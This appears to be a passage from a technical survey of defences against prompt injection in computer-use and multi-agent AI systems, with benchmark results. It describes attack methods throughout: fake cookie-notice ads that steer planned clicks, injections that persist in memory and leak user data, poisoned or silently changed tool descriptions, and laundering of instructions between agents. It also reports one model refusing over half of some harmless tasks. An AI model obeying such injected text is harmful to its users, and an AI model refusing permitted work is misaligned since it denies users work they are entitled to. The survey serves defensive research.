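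Ordinary software has the same weakness. Control-flow integrity stops an attacker who has corrupted a program's memory from sending the program down a path that its code doesn't contain. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) tested the strictest version that still lets programs work and found that powerful attacks remained possible in five of six programs.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) similarly distinguishes prompt injections that change an agent's actions from those that change only an action's content, such as the amount of a payment.

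In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 test cases in which the attack tampers with a decision that the user's task requires. For example, an agent has to settle a buyer's dispute, and the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that inflates the refund. Attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with one that sets rules for tools. The rules made little difference because most attacks used the expected tools and changed the values.

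### Why rules about clicks fail

Data-flow integrity is especially hard to achieve for an agent that receives screenshots and outputs clicks and keystrokes. A monitor can check the recipient in a call to an email tool, but `click(x, y)` contains only a position. The same click could close a banner on one page and make a payment on another.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, point out that a rule allowing clicks only at the position (246, 1023) would make no sense, because what appears there depends on the website, its current state and the screen's resolution. Blocking one route to a page doesn't help much either. When they stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it could still reach the site by clicking a search engine result.

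Labels don't solve the problem because the agent finds a button's position by looking at the screen, which may contain untrusted content. A policy that required trusted coordinates would therefore block nearly every click. The screen can also change before the agent acts. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds between looking and acting, long enough for an attacker to put something else under the pointer.

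### CaMeL-NOVA's branching plans

An ordinary screen agent looks at the screen before choosing each step, but the dual-LLM pattern doesn't allow the planner to do this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write the whole program in advance, with a branch for each likely screen state. This can work because the likely states at any one step are fairly predictable, even though the number of possible screens is practically unlimited.

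Their planning method is called NOVA, for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action". It divides each part of the plan into three steps:

1. **Observe.** The program gets a description of the screen from a quarantined vision model, or reads the page's text and elements.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares this description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
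3. **Act.** The interpreter takes the matching branch. If the branch needs a click, the vision model finds the position of the element that the planner described.

Suppose a user wants the monthly weather forecast for Manchester. The plan first checks whether a browser is open and whether it shows a weather site. Depending on the results, the agent opens the browser, searches for a weather site or explores the current one. If the agent can't find a button, the plan tries other descriptions of it. The planner's standing instructions cover routines that many tasks share, such as dismissing cookie notices.

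These plans are much longer than CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where tools have fixed meanings:

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on screen tasks, without NOVA | CaMeL-NOVA on screen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

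About half of a NOVA plan is fallback branches that don't run in a given run of the agent. These branches let the agent recover from surprises, but a typical plan also has 24 points where a false answer could change which steps the agent takes.

### Results on OSWorld

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. A task counts as solved if any permitted attempt succeeds.

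| Tasks | Defended agent | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 that undefended UI-TARS had solved | CaMeL with UI-TARS, without NOVA | 6.7% | 18.3% | – |
| The same 60 | CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| All 339 that the benchmark can score automatically | CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS | 15.0% | 22.7% | – |
| 109 that undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved | CaMeL-NOVA with Claude | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |

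The first two rows show how much the planning method matters. Both use UI-TARS, a small open model, for visual perception, and NOVA raised the rate of success within three attempts by 40 percentage points.

The undefended UI-TARS agent's score of 24.4% covers all 369 tasks, including 30 that the benchmark can't score and counts as successes, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores in the third row. Without those 30 tasks, the undefended agent solved 60 of 339, or 17.7%, in one attempt. The defended agent solved 15.0% in one attempt and 22.7% in three. It also had a separate, much stronger model to write its plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence.

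The "up to 19%" improvement that the paper claims for small models is relative, from 24.4% to 29.0%. Both figures include the 30 unscored tasks, and the 29.0% was measured with three attempts allowed.

The claim that larger models retain up to 57% of their performance comes from the last row. Claude solved 109 tasks in one attempt without the defence. With the defence, it solved 62 of those in up to five attempts, and 31 (28%) in one. The measure leaves out any other tasks that the defended agent could solve. Foerster and colleagues describe success over several attempts as an upper bound, because someone has to identify the attempt that worked. A real agent also can't always undo a failed attempt before trying again.

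Limiting the agents to 15 steps lowered undefended Claude's score to 37.7%, from a published 58.1% with 50 steps. Undefended agents have since improved, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with up to 100 steps.

Better planners may help defended agents too. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, and the other seven solved four to six each. Changing the vision model made little difference on the set of 60 tasks.

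On 17 tasks, with up to five attempts for the defended agents, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it reran the planner with the full history at every step. It solved 66.7% of the 60 tasks within five attempts, about the same as CaMeL-NOVA. To let it choose between branches, the researchers had to allow its planner to read yes-or-no answers, with limits on how often it could do so.

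### Branch steering

In branch steering, a false observation sends the agent down a harmful branch already in its plan. For example, a plan may include a step to click the accept button if a cookie notice is visible. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The quarantined model returns the advertisement's position, the interpreter clicks there, and the browser opens the attacker's site. The advertisement needs no instruction to the agent because the planner had already included the click.

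The attacker needs to guess only part of the plan. Almost every web task may involve a cookie notice, and NOVA's standing instructions result in plans with similar steps for handling it. These shared routines help the agent finish its tasks, but they also make it easier to attack because they are predictable.

Foerster and colleagues argue that an attacker must meet more conditions to do more serious harm. One false answer in a routine step may be enough to redirect the agent to another site. Diverting money requires at least two false answers that fit together, such as false positions for the recipient field and the confirmation button, in a task that already includes a transfer. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something private and sends something out.

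The plan rules out steps that the planner didn't write, but a planned click can still have unintended effects if it lands in the wrong place. A plan can also be too general to offer much protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes tests of CaMeL without policies in which the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tools the agent used, and two injections succeeded.

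### Why redundant checks failed

Foerster and colleagues tried checking the quarantined model's answers against other evidence. In the first check, a second model compared the answer with the page's underlying structure, which labels some advertisements. The second check added a model from another company, which examined the screenshot. The researchers expected an attack designed for one model to be less likely to fool another.

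The first check flagged six of ten attacks that used a standard advertisement and raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The combined checks flagged five of ten attacks that used an ad format in which the advertiser can write part of the page's code, and raised false alarms on three of the 17 harmless tasks.

An advertiser who writes part of the page can control both what appears on the screen and the structure used to check it. The model examining the screenshot still has to distinguish a real cookie notice from a good imitation. Making the model stricter causes it to reject real notices, and these rejections accounted for nearly all the false alarms.

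In a second attack, the researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model chose a real but wrong link elsewhere on the page and gave a plausible reason. The checks missed this because the answer didn't point to the advertisement. Both checks were models interpreting material an attacker could influence, so they had the same weakness as filters for hostile text.

*Secure-CUA* (2026) aims to guarantee that a click lands on the intended target without relying on a second opinion. It derives a small program from trusted context and fixes it before using the untrusted parts of the screen. The guarantee depends on isolating untrusted content correctly and locating the target accurately. The program may still take in false information from untrusted content, which may lead to the wrong action even if the click is accurate.

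### Checking requests instead of clicks

Meng and colleagues avoid the ambiguity of clicks by checking HTTP requests, the messages that the browser sends to a website. These requests usually have a definite meaning. On GitLab, for instance, adding a key that gives someone access to the user's account sends a request to a specific address, whichever buttons the agent clicked.

ceLLMate uses an *agent sitemap*, a list in which a website's developers describe what each request does. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's task and selects from a set of prewritten policies. The user confirms the selection. One policy might allow an Amazon purchase of up to $50. It should also limit the number of purchases, or the agent could buy two $49 baskets.

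To test the enforcement, the researchers used scripts to imitate an agent that an attacker had completely taken over. The user's task was only to comment on a bug report or vote for it. The scripts attempted all 12 GitLab attacks from the WASP benchmark, including deleting a project and adding an attacker's key. ceLLMate blocked all 12 because each needed a request that the policy didn't allow.

Meng and colleagues conclude that ceLLMate blocks branch steering because it never uses the screen to interpret an action. But they acknowledge that it can't prevent misuse of permitted actions. If the harmful branch uses a request that the policy permits, ceLLMate lets it through.

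### COBRA's limits on each branch

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, combine a branching plan with a modified version of ceLLMate's monitor. Their system, COBRA, works as follows:

1. The planner writes a program from the user's request and from descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved.
2. If a critical value or condition could come only from untrusted content, COBRA asks the user about it before running anything.
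3. Ordinary code identifies the branches in the program. The planner then lists the destinations, operations and argument values that each branch permits.
4. During the run, the quarantined model reports what is on the screen in a fixed format, such as a number or a date. The interpreter uses these answers to choose a branch.
5. The monitor checks every HTTP request and MCP tool call against the limits for the current branch. A nested branch inherits the limits of the branches around it, and permissions expire when the agent leaves a branch.

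Suppose Alice asks her agent to buy a kettle if it costs no more than $50. The branch for buying it permits a checkout request with a price of up to $50. A misleading product page makes the quarantined model output a price of $40 when the kettle costs $80. The agent takes the wrong branch, but the monitor blocks the purchase because the request contains the real price.

The limits depend on how well the planner understands the request. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct limits by hand for 30 test cases and compared them with those from COBRA's planner. The planner's limits gave the right decisions in 28 cases, blocked an authorised operation in one, and allowed an unauthorised operation in the other.

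### STEER-Bench

The same researchers built STEER-Bench to measure branch steering. Its 101 tasks range from bank transfers to changes in medication doses. Some tasks have several versions, which gives 199 attacks and 138 runs without an attack. Only 74 of the attacks could run on agents without COBRA's extra features. Of these, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against an ordinary agent using UI-TARS and 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA.

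None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of utility when there was no attack. It blocked legitimate actions in four of the 138 harmless runs, all in tests of permissions across successive or nested branches.

To find out which protections mattered, the researchers repeated each attack with one of them switched off. The table shows attack success rates.

| Protection tested | Attacks | COBRA with this protection off | CaMeL-NOVA |
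|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on values in web requests | 26 | 100% | 96% |
| Limits on destinations | 24 | 100% | 88% |
| Checks on MCP tool calls | 15 | 67% | – |
| The same limits for web requests and MCP calls | 72 | 100% | 89% |
| Critical values only from trusted sources | 33 | 55% | 100% |
| Detection of changed site or tool descriptions | 5 | 80% | – |
| Separation of planning from reading | 9 | 67% | 89% |
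| Permissions that end with the branch | 10 | 100% | 40% |
| Limits across nested branches | 5 | 80% | 100% |

Overall, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded when the relevant protection was off. Another check may have stopped the rest, or the model may have refused them. Each protection is therefore necessary, at least against attacks designed to target it.

CaMeL-NOVA ran without data policies, so the figure of 87.8% doesn't measure what CaMeL can do with them. Foerster and colleagues left them out to test the worst case, since policies are hard to write for clicks. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes CaMeL runs in which 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded with policies off and none succeeded with them on, although utility was much lower with them on. Zingrillo and colleagues agree that CaMeL and FIDES could enforce the same restrictions as COBRA on protected tool calls if their policies contained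 the same rules.

CaMeL-NOVA's result of 89% against attacks meant to add an action to the plan is also surprising, since its design should make such additions impossible. The benchmark counts harmful outcomes, not departures from the plan, so a planned click in the wrong place might explain the result.

Zingrillo and colleagues designed both the defence and the benchmark, and four of the five also worked on CaMeL-NOVA, so the attacks may match the harms that COBRA's limits cover best. Zhang and colleagues provide independent evidence that attacks can succeed without using unexpected tools. The attacks in their study had much lower success rates, which suggests that the 90.5% depends heavily on the model and the choice of attacks.

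### Results on other benchmarks

Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA's protections on four benchmarks built by other groups.

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Cases | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | Attempts to make a desktop agent act without authorisation | 51 | 51 |
| WASP | Injections in web pages | 21 | 19 |
| MCPTox | Hostile tool descriptions | 1,223 | 1,210 |
| MCPSecBench | Impersonated or altered tools, and flaws in the surrounding software | 17 | 9 |
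| Total | | 1,312 | 1,289 |

The total is weak evidence about branch steering, because 93% of the cases come from MCPTox. CaMeL-NOVA also blocked all 51 attacks in OS-Harm, where separating planning from reading was enough to stop them.

The WASP results show how much COBRA depends on sitemaps. Without a sitemap, COBRA can limit which sites the agent contacts but can't distinguish between operations on the same site. When tested without sitemaps, it blocked five attacks that involved another site, but 14 attacks that stayed on the same site succeeded. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19. The other two attacks depended on the meaning of a comment that the agent was allowed to post.

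Few websites publish such sitemaps, so the researchers wrote a program that explores a site and drafts one for people to review. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks.

On 361 ordinary tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with MCP tools, COBRA completed 36.8% within five attempts using GPT-5 for planning and UI-TARS for interpreting the screen. UI-TARS alone completed 23.5%. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8%, while an ordinary Sonnet 5 agent completed 51.0%. The defence therefore lowered the completion rate when the model stayed the same, and the gain in the first comparison probably came from adding a stronger planner.

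COBRA also completed 36 of 86 tasks that both versions of the benchmark share, while CaMeL-NOVA completed 22. But COBRA had MCP tools and five attempts per task, and CaMeL-NOVA's total of 22 matches its result with three attempts.

### Conditions that COBRA can't verify

COBRA limits what the agent can do in a branch, but it doesn't establish that the condition for entering it is true. Suppose a shop owner authorises refunds of up to $100 for goods that arrive damaged. A dishonest buyer sends a convincing picture of damage, and the agent refunds $80. The plan includes the refund, and the amount and recipient are within the limits, but the owner never meant to refund undamaged goods.

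COBRA tries to avoid this by asking the user whenever authorisation depends on information available only from untrusted content. In one test, the user asks the agent to send an order to the saved delivery address, and COBRA asks for the address. It asked for clarification in 20 of 22 cases where the request left out something critical, and in none of the 11 where the request was complete.

Asking the user helps only if the user can supply the answer. In a follow-up test, a simulated user gave the missing value, and the agent completed 10 of 11 harmless tasks. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, the agent stopped and completed none of them. No attack succeeded in either case. Zingrillo and colleagues say these tests don't show that COBRA can verify arbitrary facts.

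Some values never reach the monitor. If the kettle's checkout request contains only a product number, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or review could show a false one. COBRA also doesn't limit how many times the agent can repeat a permitted request, so the agent might buy the kettle twice.

Other actions bypass the monitor because they don't use HTTP or MCP. An email program may send mail through a different protocol, and a desktop program can change files directly. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes connecting each registered route, including the screen, the command line and MCP, to the operation it finally reaches. Someone still has to find and register every route the agent could use.

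## Memory, tool descriptions and several agents

COBRA and most of the other designs protect a single task carried out by one agent with tools the developer trusts. But many assistants keep memory between tasks, connect to tools written by outsiders, and hand work to other agents. Each of these features can carry untrusted text into places that must be free of it for the guarantee to hold.

### Instructions that wait in memory

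A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so the program around it saves notes and later adds the relevant ones to the model's context. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, point out that these notes go into the system prompt, next to the developer's instructions. A stranger's text that the agent first read through an email tool can therefore reappear in the part of the context that the model trusts most, where defences that cover only tool output miss it.

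They built an email assistant to measure the danger. The attacker sends one email, and the agent saves its instruction to memory when the user asks to see the inbox. When the user later mentions something sensitive, such as their income in a question about tax, the agent emails that message to the attacker. An automated search tuned the attack to each kind of memory and each defence. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro when 100 harmless sessions separated the attacker's email from the sensitive message.

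| Defence | List of notes | Extracted facts | Searchable transcripts | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Save only the user's messages | – | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Save nothing after reading untrusted content | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | – |
| Label memories and sessions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models vary widely in how vulnerable they are to these attacks. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark on other models without a defence, and up to 80% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2.5 and none against GPT-5.5.

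A saved instruction can also do harm without causing an extra tool call. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an imported note that tells an agent to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves the rule. After the note is gone, the user asks for a routine summary of money owed to Northstar Travel, and the agent names Harbor Clearing instead. Across four agent set-ups, 59% to 76% of such saved rules changed a later decision. In 56% of cases on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the task and showed no sign of trouble. These figures count only rules that the agent had already saved, and the first task explicitly asked it to adopt a working convention, so they don't measure how often an agent would save a stranger's rule unprompted.

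### Labels that outlast a session

The last defence in the table is an information-flow policy with four rules:

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Anything the agent saves gets the session's current label.
4. The agent can't send anything in a tainted session.

This policy provably stops the attack. The agent saved the attacker's instruction after reading the inbox, so that memory is tainted. Retrieving a tainted memory taints the session, so when a later session retrieves this memory, the monitor blocks the email to the attacker. But the agent could also no longer read an email and answer it, so its score on two of seven kinds of ordinary task fell to zero.

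Jiang and colleagues ran the published code and found that attacks still succeeded against GLM-5 in two of 20 cases with each of two kinds of memory. The program kept two separate records of whether a session was tainted. Searching the inbox updated one, but the email tool checked the other. The logs don't show whether a stored memory caused these leaks. Either way, the proof didn't apply to them, because the code didn't follow the rules the proof assumes.

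A label recording where a saved memory came from matters more than the memory's wording. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that summarising can remove the visible text of an injection before the agent saves the summary, so a filter has nothing to detect. The summary may still contain the attacker's account number or a false rule.

FIDES, the agent with a label on its planner's context, doesn't solve this by itself because it erases its labels when a run ends, according to *MemLineage* (2026). MemLineage stores each label with the memory entry, so anything derived from an outsider's text stays marked in later sessions. Labels on secrets also need to last between sessions. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report three days later. A monitor can protect the forecast in that report only if the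 agent saved its label too.

### SPA's labelled memory

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for requests that build on earlier ones. For example, a user might ask the agent on Monday to fetch a company's invoice and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the planner reads the saved invoice, the hidden instruction can change Tuesday's plan. Even if the plan is correct, the account number can redirect the payment.

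Starting each request in a fresh session would keep the invoice away from the planner, but then the planner wouldn't know that the agent had saved it. SPA splits every saved result into three parts:

| Part | In the example | Where SPA uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The invoice, with its account number | Tools and the quarantined model, during a run |
| Label | Untrusted, plus who may see it | The checker that examines each plan |
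| Description | "Invoice from Acme", its format and the request that produced it | The planner |

The planner writes the description on Monday as part of its plan, before any tool runs, so nothing in the invoice can influence it. But the description may be wrong. If the search returned another company's invoice, the planner would still find it listed under Acme.

On Tuesday, the planner receives the new request and the descriptions of saved results. It writes a complete plan with an explicit step to retrieve the invoice. The checker then gives the retrieved value *x* the label

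label(*x*) = stored label ⊔ *pc*

where *pc* is the label of the conditions that control this step. The value can only become more restricted than it was when the agent saved it. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan before anything runs. It examines both branches of every condition, and a plan can't overwrite a variable, which should rule out the skipped-assignment leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

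To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. The injections were in place from the start. All runs used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

| Version of SPA | Utility, single requests | Attack success, single requests | Utility, successive requests | Attack success, successive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
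| With label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Without label checks, and the planner reads saved values | – | – | 65.9% | 0.6% |

The 0.2% is two of 949 attacks, and SPA had rejected the plan in both cases, so the benchmark probably counted them by mistake. But the last row shows that the test was weak, because almost no attack succeeded even when later planners could read the attacker's saved text. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the injections were meant for single tasks. An attack written to stay in memory and take effect later, like the one Das and colleagues used, would be a much better test.

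The descriptions worked well. When an earlier request had saved something useful, the planner retrieved it 95% of the time without label checks and 90% with them. Utility fell because the checks stopped about 45% of runs. SPA has no endorsement, so it can't pay even a genuine invoice if the payment tool requires trusted input.

In PerMIT, a design by Jiang and colleagues, the planner can refer to untrusted memories only by name until a person or a language model approves them at a *gate*. The gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A machine-checked proof shows that every argument of a sensitive tool call is either something the user typed or a value approved for that tool.

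The approval doesn't expire, though. It is tied to the value and the tool but not to the task, the purpose or the position of the argument, so an address that Alice approves for one email stays approved for later emails. In tests on the Trojan Hippo benchmark, no attack succeeded when a language model made the approval decisions. But a gate that approved everything let through at most 10% of attacks, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the model would judge a convincing forgery.

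### Poisoned tool descriptions

A planner has to know what its tools do, so the program gives it each tool's name, description and list of arguments. When a tool comes from an outside MCP server, whoever runs the server writes this text. The text enters the model's context when the agent registers the tool, before the agent has used any tool (*MCP-ITP*, 2026). An attacker can therefore hide an instruction there instead of sending it in an email. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that argument descriptions can also contain instructions, and that certain wording makes a model favour the attacker's tool over a trusted one.

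Malicious tool descriptions undermine the dual-LLM pattern, which assumes that the plan comes only from trusted input. CaMeL's privileged model reads the tool descriptions before it writes the plan. If a malicious description causes the model to add a step, the interpreter will execute it like any other. Control-flow integrity still formally holds, because the step is part of the plan.

Alice could read the descriptions before she connects a server, but the server can change them afterwards. *MCP-38* (2026) calls this a *rug pull*. It reports that current MCP clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, don't warn users when a tool's definition changes.

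The usual remedy is to *pin* the version the user approved. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that the client store a *hash* of each description when it first registers the tool. A hash is a short value calculated from the text, and in practice any edit changes it. If the hash later differs, the client raises an alarm and asks for approval again. The server's operator can also sign its definitions to show who published them. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists a scanner, MCP-Scan, that enforces pins, and COBRA also checks for changed descriptions.

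A pin proves only that the text is the same as before. Four problems remain:

- **The first version may be hostile.** The client then preserves the attack along with the rest of the description.
- **The tool can change behind its description.** *MCP-38* lists servers that update their code, depend on compromised software or redirect requests to another machine. None of this alters the pinned text.
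- **The user may not see everything the model reads.** *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes descriptions in which the approval screen omits text that still reaches the model. It notes that ETDI, a scheme for authenticating tool definitions, doesn't prevent this.
- **Honest servers change too.** Each update needs a new approval, which adds to approval fatigue.

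SPA has an optional mode that keeps tool descriptions away from the planner. A model reads only the user's request and invents the tools the task seems to need, such as one that reads a file. The planner writes its plan for these imaginary tools. Another model then reads the real descriptions and matches each imaginary tool to an installed one. A hostile description might still get its tool chosen, but it can't add a step to the plan.

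The matching failed in about three quarters of runs. Without label checks, utility on single requests fell from 53.0% to 14.1%, and the agent completed no travel tasks. For now, hiding the descriptions reduces utility far more than pinning them does.

### When one agent instructs another

In some systems, a parent agent receives the user's request and calls child agents as if they were tools. Each child treats the parent as its user, which gives untrusted text another way to become an instruction.

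Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The parent called one child to read the applicant database, had its quarantined model summarise the result, and called a second child to send the message:

```
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

An attacker had placed an instruction in the database. It did not change the plans that the parent and the first child followed, because neither planner read the data. But the parent's program pasted the summary into the second child's request. The second child's planner read the attacker's words as part of its user's instruction and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

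Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove it is possible in any system of at least two such agents where a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results along freely. If the agent that uses the tool has a child, it can build the child's instruction from the result. If it has a parent, it can return the result to the parent, which can use it in a second request to the same agent.

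### Multi-CaMeL

Multi-CaMeL gives each call to a child agent two channels:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the supplied text to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"text": summary},
)
```

The child's planner reads the message but not the values in `variables`. Its program fetches the values at run time and treats them as untrusted data. The parent's interpreter rejects a call if the message depends on any tool's output, so the separation doesn't rely on the parent's model following the convention. The values keep their CaMeL tags when passed to the child.

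These rules produce a plan for the whole system. The parent's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. It contains each child's instructions, which determine that child's plan. Replacing every call to a child with that child's plan, down to the lowest level, gives one large plan that does not depend on untrusted text. Each planner can still write its own part when its parent calls it.

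The researchers tested the design on MultiAgentDojo, which splits AgentDojo's tools among two to four child agents in each suite. Each attack figure covers 949 runs.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: CaMeL in each agent | Attack success: Multi-CaMeL | Utility: no defence | Utility: CaMeL in each agent | Utility: Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
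| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. But there were only about nine such attacks, and none was designed to cross from one agent to another. So the argument about the two channels is better support for Multi-CaMeL than the drop in the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero.

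Utility was about nine percentage points lower on average than with CaMeL in each agent, though the drop was much smaller for Fable 5. That model refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, it scored 84.4% under both defences. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the extra loss averaged 3.2 points. Some tasks there failed because a child agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period. The parent agent had already committed to its plan and used the substitute without detecting the mismatch.

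### Choices that untrusted data can still make

Multi-CaMeL keeps untrusted data out of the instructions a parent agent sends to a child agent, but the data can still affect which instruction is sent. For example, the parent's plan may send one prepared message if a tool returns a certain value and another if it doesn't. An attacker who controls that value can choose which message the child receives, which is branch steering across two agents.

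Untrusted data can also supply the arguments of planned calls. In one test run, the system took Dora's email address from her website and used it to invite her to a Slack workspace. Anyone who could edit the page could have substituted their own address and received the invitation. A data policy might have blocked this, but the researchers ran all their tests without such policies.

Multi-CaMeL's implementation also inherits the skipped-assignment flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, so the interpreter might treat a message as trusted when it depends on untrusted data. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed plans, so it avoids CaMeL's leak through retries.

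The guarantee covers only agents arranged as a tree, in which each child has one parent. Agents that share a message queue or call each other in a cycle would need new rules. Memory is also a problem, because a child that keeps its conversation between calls may bring old untrusted output into its planner's context.

### An email summary that travels

The following example combines SPA's memory with Multi-CaMeL's channels, a combination that neither group tested. A supplier sends Alice an email about a delivery, which contains an instruction to forward her private calendar to the supplier. On Monday, Alice asks her agent to summarise the email, check her calendar and add whether she is free on the delivery day, and save the result. A week later, she asks for the summary to be sent to Bob, a colleague who is allowed to see her calendar. A second agent handles her messages.

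| Step | Item | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice makes Monday's request | The request and the plan | Trusted | Public |
| 2. The agent reads the email | The email | Untrusted | Public |
| 3. The agent checks the calendar | Alice's own entries | Trusted | Secret |
| 4. The quarantined model combines them | The summary | Untrusted | Secret |
| 5. The agent saves the result | The summary | Untrusted | Secret |
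| | The planner's description of it | Trusted | Public |
| 6. Alice makes the new request | The request and the new plan | Trusted | Public |
| 7. The agent retrieves the result | The summary | Untrusted | Secret |
| 8. The agent calls the second agent | The message "Send the supplied text to Bob" | Trusted | Public |
| | The summary, as a variable | Untrusted | Secret |
| 9. The second agent sends the message | The recipient, Bob | Trusted | Public |
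| | The text | Untrusted | Secret |

The monitor should allow the last call if its policy requires a trusted recipient, accepts untrusted text and permits Bob to read the secret. SPA's own rule can't express this policy because it applies one integrity requirement to all of a tool's arguments, so requiring a trusted recipient would also block the untrusted summary. CaMeL's policies can set different requirements for the recipient and the text.

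If the agent loses the "untrusted" label in step 5, the summary may return to the planner's context as trusted text, and any instruction still in it could add a step to the new plan. Without the "secret" label, a later plan could send the summary to the supplier and reveal when Alice is free. If the first agent pastes the summary into its message in step 8, the second agent's planner will treat the supplier's words as a request from Alice.

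Correct labels don't make the summary true, so Bob may still receive a false delivery date. If Bob's agent reads his messages, it should label this text as untrusted, even though it came from Alice's account.

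## What the designs cost and how they are used

An agent that checks every message against labels will refuse to send some that Alice wants sent. How often this happens depends largely on where her task's instructions are. If they are all in her request, the agent can plan its steps before it reads anything a stranger wrote. If some are in an email, the agent must either follow the email's instructions or leave the task unfinished.

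### Why isolation loses tasks

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to pay the bill in a named file. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a task that an agent can plan completely in advance. The agent reads the file and then sends the money. The file supplies the amount and account number, but the steps come from the user.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that needs a branch. Alice asks her agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to her calendar. The planner can write both branches in advance, but the email still determines which one runs.

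A planner can't write the steps for "do what this email asks" in advance, because the steps are in the email. It could write a loop that accepts an instruction for any tool, as CaMeL's planner once did, but such a plan restricts almost nothing. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary websites cause a milder form of the problem. For example, a checkout page may tell a shopper to log in first, and the agent has to follow that instruction to finish the task, even though it comes from an outsider.

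Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks need a plan that changes during the run. Costa and colleagues classed 20 of the 97 as data dependent. If the two groups judged the tasks alike, the other 14 resemble the meeting request, where a plan with branches is enough. AgentDojo therefore contains few of the tasks on which a fixed plan does worst.

### LLMbda's agent on the banking suite

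Garby and colleagues tested their agent, Randori, on AgentDojo's banking suite, which pairs 16 user tasks with nine attacks. They ran each pair three times with each of three models, for 432 attacked runs per model and 1,296 in total. They also reran CaMeL on two of the models, both with and without its policies enabled. The table gives utility with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

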